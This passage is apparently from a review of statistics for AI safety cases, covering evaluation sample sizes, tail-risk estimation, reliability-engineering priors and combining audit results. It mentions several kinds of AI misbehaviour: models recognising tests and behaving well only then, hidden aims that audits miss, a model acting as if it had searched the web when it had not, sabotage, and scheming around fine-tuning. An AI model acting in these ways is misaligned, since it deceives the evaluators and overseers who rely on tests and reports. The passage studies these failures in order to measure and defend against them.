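Measured correlations can be larger than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention people by name, gave four models 120 prompts, five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Standard errors shrink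 with the square root of the sample size, so the test's effective sample size was about a ninth of the number of questions.

An expert who attacks a model in a long conversation, choosing each message based on the last reply, has run one trial, regardless of the number of messages. If the expert sends 100 messages and fails, someone who counts them as 100 trials will claim an upper bound of 3%. Counted correctly, one failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that another would succeed. Five give 45%, provided each starts afresh, with a different expert or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting messages as trials.

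Evaluation awareness could make the trials dependent on one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an unsafe model recognises the whole test and behaves well throughout. It then has at least a 50% chance of a clean run, whether the test has 500 prompts or 5 million. The likelihood ratio for unsafe against safe therefore cannot fall below 1/2, so a clean run can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe. A laboratory's error rate limits the value of a DNA match in the same way.

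### Test prompts and real use

A clean run sets a limit on the failure rate for prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that it sets no limit on the rate in real use unless one assumes some connection between the test prompts and real requests. If a model fails on half of all requests in Welsh but on none in English, a test with only English prompts will come out clean however many prompts it contains.

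Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 messages from a public collection of chats. On a scale of similarity in meaning, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.19 with one another but only 0.055 with the real messages. She concedes that this shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. The benchmark prompts may resemble real attacks quite well, but she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

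OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This also makes the test harder to recognise. A model asked to classify transcripts labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones.

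The simulation was better than difficult prompts at predicting what would happen after release. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before. In one case, though, it greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Simulating more conversations would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected for those differences.

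### Showing that a capability is absent

Developers often want to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn this into a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer has to reject the null hypothesis that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at or above some threshold rate. If the model never succeeds in the trials, the required sample sizes are the same as for the 5% limit for the coding model, or 299 trials for a threshold of 1%. They applied the test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had reported a capability as absent after too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

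A test that allows no successes will also reject many acceptable models. Suppose the developer wants at most a 5% chance of clearing a model that succeeds 1% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of failing one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. A fixed-length test then needs 628 trials and must allow up to two successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which the developer updates the likelihood ratio after every trial. In this example, each trial without a success multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, and each success multiplies it by 10. The developer declares the capability absent when the ratio falls to 1/20 and present when it reaches 20. A run with no successes ends after 332 trials, and a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 72% chance of such a run. One success adds about 254 trials to the number needed to declare the capability absent. Bukkapatnam and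 Karuturi report that the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

The sequential test accounts in advance for the possibility of extending the test after a failure. The developer who extended a test after one failure had not done this, and so raised its error rate to 7.6%. Newer methods give more freedom by using e-processes, which are running scores that have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the null hypothesis is true. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to estimate a model's average risk while choosing the most informative questions, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the related e-values to search for failure modes. Here too, what the guarantee covers depends on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that there is no failure mode, the guarantee limits false alarms, and an audit that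 finds no failure mode does not establish that there is none.

Testing for more capabilities creates more chances for a mistake. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of wrongly ruling out at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of clean trials needed for each capability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a less strict version based on the Simes correction. A developer needs the correction if its safety case relies on the ten findings separately, but not if it releases the model only when all ten tests are clean, because a model with even one of the capabilities would still have to pass the test for that one.

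Williams and colleagues used a similar correction to look for kinds of misbehaviour not listed beforehand. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would find any that occurred at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. The audit then has a 95% chance of finding them all if each occurs about 20 times on average, a rate of 0.00286%. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%, but it assumes that the audit would detect a kind that occurs only once. Even the higher figure assumes that the audit never misses a kind that occurs at least ten times, and the evidence for that is one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have caught in an earlier model.

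A low success rate may also reflect weak testing. Better instructions or tools could bring out an ability that thousands of trials missed, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capabilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) build this into a model in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, where the result of testing is the most dangerous ability any test detected. That result is a lower limit on the system's true ability, and it falls furthest below it where tests are scarce. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore advises less confidence in arguments from inability as a system's results approach the danger threshold.

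If a model scores zero on every task, developers can still estimate how close it is to success. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests dividing a task into smaller steps and estimating the chance of overall success from the results on each step. A model that completes each of five steps 20% of the time, independently, would complete the whole task about once in 3,000 attempts. A test of 100 attempts at the whole task would almost certainly record no successes, but developers could still estimate the rate from the steps. The estimate is too low if a model that completes one step tends to complete the others too.

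### Finding failures that sampling would miss

Kaur concedes that her mathematics is elementary and goes back to a 1983 medical article on the rule of three. She also concedes that her harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few measurements, and that the eight test sets she reviewed don't all measure the same thing. She does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is too rare to test for. Her limit on feasible tests, 100,000 independent trials, is also an assumption, and OpenAI's sample was seven times as large. A sample of that size still has only a 7% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

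Kaur concedes that her sample sizes apply to trials that produce harm at the model's natural rate. A method that makes rare failures more common, and then corrects for this, could need far fewer trials. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use such a method, importance sampling, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed why single answers are misleading by giving five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had answered 74% harmfully at least once.

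To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often. They sample from the altered version and weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version counts as a thousandth of an answer. The average of these weights estimates the original model's harm rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

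This method avoids the need for Kaur's sample sizes, but a low estimate is reassuring only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If some kind of harmful answer is still rare in the altered model, the sample will probably contain none, and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and it measures the risk of each request separately, so the developer still has to find the dangerous requests.

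Jones and colleagues try to predict how dangerous the worst request will be by measuring how likely each test request is to produce harm, taking the ten most dangerous, and extending the trend to a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across their experiments on worst-case risk, about a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how likely 12 models are to consume extreme amounts of computing resources, another rare behaviour.

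All these estimates apply only to the kinds of request the researchers sampled. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Williams and colleagues warn that if a new model has abilities or tools its predecessors lacked, old conversations may never prompt the failures that the new abilities or tools make possible, in which case even a corrected sample will miss them.

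## Failure-free operation and conservative prior beliefs

Nuclear, aviation and car engineers have long had to judge systems that fail too rarely for a test to show a failure. A reactor's protection system, for example, acts only when the reactor gets close to a dangerous state and has to be shut down. Engineers call each of these occasions a demand and set a limit on the probability that the system fails on one. Assessors typically run the system on thousands of simulated demands, see no failures, and have to decide what this implies about the system they are about to install.

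### What 95% confidence means

If the limit is one failure in 1,000 demands, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the system meets it after about 3,000 failure-free demands, by the rule of three (2,995 exactly). Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that such a claim typically means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The procedure gives a correct bound in at least 95% of its uses, but this does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

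The confidence level of a test procedure can differ a lot from the probability that a system with no failures in testing meets its reliability limit. For example, an assessor might test 1,000 protection systems against a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, when 900 of them fail slightly more often than that and 100 fail once in 100,000 demands. The assessor tests each system on 2,995 demands and calculates a 95% upper bound on its failure probability from the number of failures. The bound is too low for about 45 systems, the unreliable ones that happened not to fail, so the procedure is right more than 95% of the time. But only about 142 systems have no failures, including those 45, so a system with no failures has about a 68% probability of meeting the limit.

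Bayesians also speak of "95% confidence", but they mean a degree of belief that this system meets the limit, given the test results and a prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call the two meanings radically different, although people base decisions on either. Anyone who states a confidence level in a safety case should specify which meaning they intend.

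### 275 million miles

The best-known classical calculation of this kind, in Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND study *Driving to Safety*, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

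Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time, with no fatal crash. Human drivers would have a 98.6% chance of covering that distance without a death, so the record gave almost no evidence about the cars' rate of fatal crashes. The 95% upper bound on that rate was about 210 times the human rate.

Even 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies during the test. If the cars are 20% safer than people, a test needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. Common events are much easier to study. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes of any severity per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough. But for deaths and injuries, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "simply drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence.

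The calculation also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same throughout. Lorenzo Strigini accepts that this is normally false, but in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, he defends the calculation because it shows whether the evidence would support a claim under the best possible conditions. If the evidence would not support the claim even then, the claim is too optimistic under any other conditions.

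### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Strigini had made a more general version of the argument with Bev Littlewood in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They started from the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

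They considered an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and then sees the software run for t₀ hours without failing. On their model, the probability that it survives another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failure. For an even chance of a billion further hours, the test has to last a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A strong prior belief can replace most of this testing, but then the test contributes very little. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 has to hold nearly that belief before the test begins.

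Littlewood and Strigini then asked what could justify such a belief, and found each source of evidence too weak. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave an 8% chance of failure. Running several independently written programs side by side helps less than hoped, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Debugging removes the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

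Combining these sources helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. The advice was to design the surrounding system so that nobody's life depends on software being that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by barring assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Later authors often cited the paper as if it had set a fixed limit of that kind. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that it had and called it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. They noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt was now whether the test equipment would detect every failure. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, from a failure probability of one in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor's protection system to one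 in a billion for the system proposed for a new British reactor.

### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

A complete prior gives a probability to every range of failure rates, and few assessors have evidence for that much detail. Assessors usually pick a convenient curve, which adds unjustified assumptions. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

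Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before testing, that a protection system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. This was the developers' goal. The safety case needs only the weaker claim that it fails on at most one in 1,000, and the system has just handled 1,000 demands without a failure. Infinitely many priors fit the 90% belief, and the least favourable one follows from two choices:

- The 90% could lie anywhere from zero to one in 100,000. A clean record is least probable at the top of this range, so placing all 90% at exactly one in 100,000 gives the system the least credit for passing.
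- The other 10% could lie anywhere above one in 100,000. Anything up to one in 1,000 would still satisfy the claim, so the worst prior puts none of it there. A very unreliable system would probably have failed during the test, so the doubt that best survives a clean record lies just above one in 1,000.

This leaves a prior with two points, and Bayes' theorem gives the rest. If θ is the prior belief, ε the developers' goal, b the claimed limit and n the number of failure-free demands:

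worst-case confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Zhao and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with the stated belief gives a lower figure. In the example, the first term is 0.9 × 0.990, or 0.891, and the second is 0.1 × 0.368, or 0.037. The worst-case confidence is 0.891/0.928, or 96%.

If the assessor had instead chosen a convenient curve that spread the 10% doubt evenly over all failure probabilities above one in 100,000, nearly all of it would have fallen on systems that fail so often that the test would have exposed them. The doubt remaining after the test would then be 0.004% instead of 4%, a thousandfold difference due entirely to the shape of the curve.

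The result also depends heavily on the stated belief:

| Prior belief that the goal is met | Worst-case confidence after 1,000 failure-free demands | Demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 73% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 96% | 755 |
| 99% | 99.6% | none |

The classical method needs 2,995 demands, about as many as the conservative method needs with a prior belief of 50%. Being conservative therefore does not always require more testing. In the RAND problem, Zhao and colleagues assume a goal of cars 100 times as safe as human drivers. Claiming that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers then takes 69 million miles without a death if the prior belief that they meet the goal is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

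No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal. An assessor who has said only that the failure probability is probably at most one in 100,000 has given no reason to think it is below one in 200,000, so the worst-case prior assigns zero probability to values that low.

### A failure, or a new version

A failure during testing changes which prior is worst. If one person dies during the test drive, the classical calculation requires about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Under the formula of Zhao and colleagues, an assessor with the 90% belief needs about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts as heavily as possible against the favourable belief.

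They take that lowest rate to be one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre. If it were one in 10¹² miles, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. Nobody can measure either rate by driving, so the lowest rate assumed in the prior needs as much scrutiny as the 90%.

Developers also update their systems, and an old version's record may not apply to the new one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. This is more than the old version's 69 million because the assessor was 90% certain that the old version met the goal, but is only 80% certain that the new one is no worse than the old. An AI developer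 that retrains its models several times a year would need evidence to support about 99% certainty each time before it could reuse much of an earlier record.

### When more successes lower confidence

These calculations treat demands as independent, but real failures can cluster, for instance when a car enters a storm that it handles badly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024) lets the assessor express doubt about independence by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this equals the overall failure probability, the demands are independent. If it is 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so a system with a failure probability of one in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of a clean record of any length.

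The next table applies their worst-case prior to the protection system, for an assessor who gives a 1% probability to such positive correlation.

| Failure-free demands | Certain of independence | 1% belief in correlation | Same 1%, with a 90% belief that the system has no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.0% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
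| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 98.9% |

In the third column, failure-free demands first raise confidence and then eliminate it. The worst prior places the favourable 90% of its probability on a rate of one failure in 100,000 demands, and a system with that rate would fail about ten times in a million demands. If a million demands pass without a failure, the only explanation left in the prior is that the successes were not independent. In practice, the test demands may all have been easy, or the equipment may not have recorded the failures. Salako and Zhao recommend finding separate evidence against such explanations instead of simply testing for longer.

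The last column avoids the collapse because a faultless system would also produce a million successes. Some reactor protection systems are simple enough for an assessor to seriously consider that they might have no faults. Salako and Zhao do not think this is true of self-driving cars, whose software relies on machine learning, and it would be at least as hard to defend for a language model.

The fall to 0.4% also reflects how little the assessor specified about their prior beliefs. If they had assigned half of the 90% belief to failure probabilities of at most one in ten million, the worst-case confidence after a million failure-free demands would be 98%. The result is therefore more a sign that a rough prior may be unsuitable for interpreting long failure-free records than a reason to distrust those records.

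A small doubt about independence can matter even when the test is much shorter. In one example, a system handles 100,000 demands without failing. Assuming independence, the assessor can be 99% confident that the system fails on fewer than about one demand in 21,000. If the assessor assigns a probability of about a third of 1% to positive correlation, the limit rises to one in ten.

A few failures can help build confidence, because a mixed record rules out perfectly correlated outcomes, under which the system would have either always failed or never failed. Further successes can then raise confidence towards certainty, but very many are needed, since each failure adds greatly to the testing required. Testing can also be futile from the start, because the worst-case confidence stays at zero, whatever the later results, if the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive correlation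 is at least as strong as the belief that the goal has been met.

### Predicting the next demands

A power company may care more about whether a system will work the next 46 times it is needed than about a limit on its failure probability. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) find the worst-case probability that software handles a given number of future demands, including when it has failed on some earlier demands.

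They compare this with an earlier calculation that used a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely. Under that prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. They then keep only the amounts of belief that this prior puts below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The least favourable prior with these three amounts requires 46,861 demands. The uniform prior needs only about a tenth as many because of details of its shape that an assessor could rarely defend.

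If the assessor divides the failure probabilities into only two ranges, a single failure makes the worst-case probability of future success zero, and no number of successes can raise it again. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result shows the assessor has not stated enough to rule out the worst case, rather than that the method is too cautious. They also repeat a warning from earlier work that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. An assessor who finds the worst prior for a limit on the failure probability and reuses it to predict performance on future demands may get an answer that is too optimistic.

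### Where the prior belief comes from

In the main example, the assessor was 90% sure before the test and at least 96% sure after it. A sceptic can fairly object that most of that final confidence came from the prior, and that a developer who wants a higher figure can just state a stronger prior belief.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no safety faults after long use. The assessor should then lower the figure to allow for doubts about the data. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues place most weight on a simple subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop. If it does not use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Salako and Zhao mention development standards as another source. An assessor might be 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 demands,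 partly because the developers had to work to a standard that sets this limit.

Both sources are weaker than they look. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the engineers who relied on this standard still had not agreed on what following it implies about a finished system. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Evidence from earlier systems also takes a lot of testing to gather. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, a 90% belief requires eight earlier systems that all met the goal of one failure in 100,000 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free demands for each system, or about 2.4 million for all eight. The 1,000 demands in the example look sufficient only because the prior already assumes evidence equivalent to those 2.4 million.

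The method's defenders concede much of the objection. Salako and Muhammad accept that the partial prior strongly influences the result for extremely high reliability, and Strigini writes that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence one can have before it. He replies that ignoring prior evidence is less realistic, since nobody would build a self-driving car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it reaches the road. A complete prior also influences the result just as much, but the influence is harder to see because it comes from the shape of a curve. With the conservative method, a reviewer can see that the conclusion depends on 90% confidence that a particular goal has been met, and can ask for the evidence.

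This defends the arithmetic well, but it doesn't show that the 90% is correct. The developer of the coding model in the earlier examples might justify a 90% belief that the model won't fail in one narrow way. For instance, a simple program outside the model could block every attempt to delete a log, and engineers could verify that program in the usual way. A 90% belief that the model has no hidden aim would need a different basis, because no developer has a set of earlier models known, after long use, to have had no hidden aims.

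## Combining several verdicts into confidence in a safety case

A developer without a track record of sound models can still collect more evidence about its new one. It might run two audits, monitor the model during internal use, and document its training. In the safety case, the developer then has to combine these results into confidence in a single claim. How much confidence they justify depends on whether the tests tend to go wrong on the same systems.

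### Two audits that miss the same models

Suppose two tests each miss 10% of unsafe systems, and a system has to pass both. If the misses are independent, the second test also misses 10% of the unsafe systems that got past the first, so 1% of unsafe systems pass both. If both tests miss the same systems, 10% of unsafe systems pass both and the second test adds nothing.

Errors in real tests are probably partly correlated, because some faults are hard for any test to find. Suppose a tenth of hidden aims are hard to find, and each audit misses 55% of these but only 5% of the others. Each audit still misses 10% overall. But about 30% of the hard cases and 0.25% of the others get past both audits, so 3.3% of all models with a hidden aim pass both.

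The next table adds a second audit, with the same error rates, to the audit of the coding model. It assumes a base rate of 10% and independent false alarms.

| Audits passed | Models with a hidden aim that pass | Models without one that pass | Probability of a hidden aim after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 80% | 1.4% |
| Two, with independent misses | 1% | 64% | 0.17% |
| Two, with some aims hard for both | 3.3% | 64% | 0.6% |
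| Two, with identical misses | 10% | 64% | 1.7% |

In the last row, a model that has passed two audits is slightly more likely to have a hidden aim than a model that has passed one. This is because the second audit catches no additional models with hidden aims, but its false alarms reject some models without them.

A developer can measure the joint miss rate directly, but showing that the two audits together miss at most 1% would take 299 model organisms, each caught by at least one audit. Showing that a single audit misses at most 10% would take 29. A developer that multiplies 10% by 10% to get 1% avoids testing about 270 more model organisms by assuming that the two audits' misses are independent.

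That assumption is doubtful if the audits share a weakness. A model that recognises one behavioural audit will probably recognise another, and two audits that use the same automated auditor may miss the same signs. An audit of behaviour and an examination of the model's internal activity have less in common, so their misses may overlap less.

### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is a method for building and judging safety cases in which the developer makes each step of the argument deductive where possible. In a deductive step, the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. This often requires a "side-claim" that states an assumption the step relies on. In the coding example, "the auditors found no hidden aim" implies "there is no hidden aim" only with the side-claim that the auditors would have found one if there were one.

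The evidence at the bottom of the argument is never certain, so an assessor has to decide whether it is strong enough to treat the claim it supports as true. A high posterior probability does not settle this, because the prior may have been just as high. Bloomfield and Rushby instead recommend confirmation measures, which compare how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. One such measure comes from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

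[P(evidence | claim true) − P(evidence | claim false)] / [P(evidence | claim true) + P(evidence | claim false)]

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is near zero for evidence that hardly distinguishes the two possibilities, and negative for evidence against the claim. In the coding audit, where the claim is that the model has no hidden aim, a pass scores (0.80 − 0.10)/(0.80 + 0.10), or 0.78. In the experiment with sabotaged research records, a pass scores (0.65 − 0.45)/(0.65 + 0.45), or 0.18.

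The measure is the likelihood ratio on a different scale, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. Some other confirmation measures do, such as the posterior probability of the claim minus its prior probability. For the coding audit, this difference is 0.39 if half of all models have a hidden aim, but only 0.009 if 1% do, because the claim was already 99% probable before the audit. An assessor should therefore state which measure they used along with the number.

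Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such numbers and think that rough judgements of "low", "medium" or "high" bring much of the benefit. Their example is a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether software gave the right output in a test. The developers had validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of the system. The value of this evidence depends on whether the requirements have changed since then. If they have, and nobody knows more about the changes, the old results would be equally likely whether or not the oracle is sound for the new version, so the measure is zero. A developer that cites an audit's success on older models should also ask whether the requirements have changed.

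### Defeaters and residual doubts

Once the argument is in place, developers and reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons it might fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a transcript in which the coding model sabotages a task. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the possibility that the model behaved well because it recognised the audit.

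For each defeater, the developer has to show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to address it, or accept it as a residual doubt. Until then, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. A safety case with 50 good audit results and one unanswered defeater could therefore fail even if its average score is high.

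*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving the search for flaws to people who want to find them, because a developer's own team will be inclined to defend its system. It compares this with a trial, in which neither lawyer is impartial but each exposes the other's weak points. It also cites an example in which outside reviewers discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident.

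Residual doubts have to be small both individually and together. A team might accept ten unresolved warnings from a tool that checks its code, but not a hundred. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI developer cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The developer may promise to watch for them after release, but the monitoring could fail. Accepting that doubt requires estimating how much harm an unknown attack would do before anyone noticed it, and there is little to base such an estimate on.

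### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the template that Feakins and colleagues criticised, which is for arguing that an AI system lacks dangerous cyber abilities. They filled in an argument for the template's claim about novel cyberattacks and calculated the confidence in one of the argument's subclaims, that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

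This claim has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five days, and the developer shuts the model down within one more day. Each subclaim has an item of evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is suitable. Another side-claim is that there are no delays between the steps, which makes seven components. Barrett and colleagues gave these components illustrative confidences between 60% and 90%.

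They combined these figures with two rules from Assurance 2.0. The product rule multiplies the seven confidences and gives 17%. The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts each confidence from 100% to get a doubt, then subtracts the sum of the seven doubts from 100%. The doubts add up to 150%, so this rule doesn't guarantee any confidence.

They then asked how high the confidence *p* in each component must be for 95% confidence in the whole:

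product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%

sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 99.29%

The two rules give almost the same result because small doubts rarely coincide. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but only the product rule needs it. The chance that at least one component fails cannot exceed the sum of the components' separate chances of failing, even if the failures are related, so the sum-of-doubts figure is always a valid lower limit on confidence.

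A pass in the coding audit would be too weak to serve as one of these components. At a base rate of 10%, it leaves 1.4% doubt, twice what each component is allowed. A full safety case also has many more components, and with 100, each would need 99.95% confidence. Both rules penalise thoroughness, since a developer that makes a hidden assumption explicit adds a component and lowers its score.

### A panel of language models

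Someone has to assign a confidence to each component, and some components are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues adapted it by using 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini as the experts, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points.

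The panel was first tested on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and whose answers were now known. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own forecasts, meaning that they matched the actual frequencies more closely. The panel then assigned probabilities to eight defeaters from the cyber template. Seven received between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. The eighth, that a model would scheme and get around its fine-tuning, received 19%.

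When Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times, the estimates had standard deviations of only four to seven points. They count this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, as it is for a judge model's repeated verdicts. Unlike the answers to the forecasting questions, the true probabilities of the defeaters are unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining human and AI experts.

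They are also cautious about the final figures, and call it an open question whether any practical method could reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require. They find the figures more useful for comparing doubts. In their example, resolving the doubt about whether new attacks may go undetected for weeks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about pressure to keep the model online would raise it only to 20%. The first doubt also looked easier to investigate, so a team with limited time should start there.

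### Different rules for different arguments

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. They now argue that the right rule depends on why an argument has several subclaims. The table applies five rules to subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims support the main claim | Rule | Confidence |
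|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | Average | 85% |
| Each addresses the whole claim, complete overlap | Highest value | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole claim, independent doubts | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

Depending on the rule, the same three numbers can therefore give a confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell how much the rule contributed. For the seven-day shutdown, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying is exactly right. Each step matters only if the previous ones succeeded, and the estimates for the later steps already assume that they did.

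The product of doubts, the rule a developer would most like to use for two audits, can understate the remaining doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence in evidence by the probability of the claim given that evidence, which already includes the prior. At a base rate of 10%, each pass leaves a doubt of 1.4%, and multiplying two such doubts gives 0.02%. The correct figure for independent audits is 0.17%, as in the earlier table, because the multiplication counts the favourable prior twice. A developer can avoid this by combining the audits' error rates and applying the prior once.

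Their treatment of side-claims can instead understate confidence. In one example, software testing gives 95% confidence and a separate code analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the doubts are independent. They then multiply this by a 90% confidence that the two methods are sufficiently diverse and independent, which gives just under 90%. If only independence is in doubt, this is too low, because testing alone supports 95%.

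### Objections to numerical confidence

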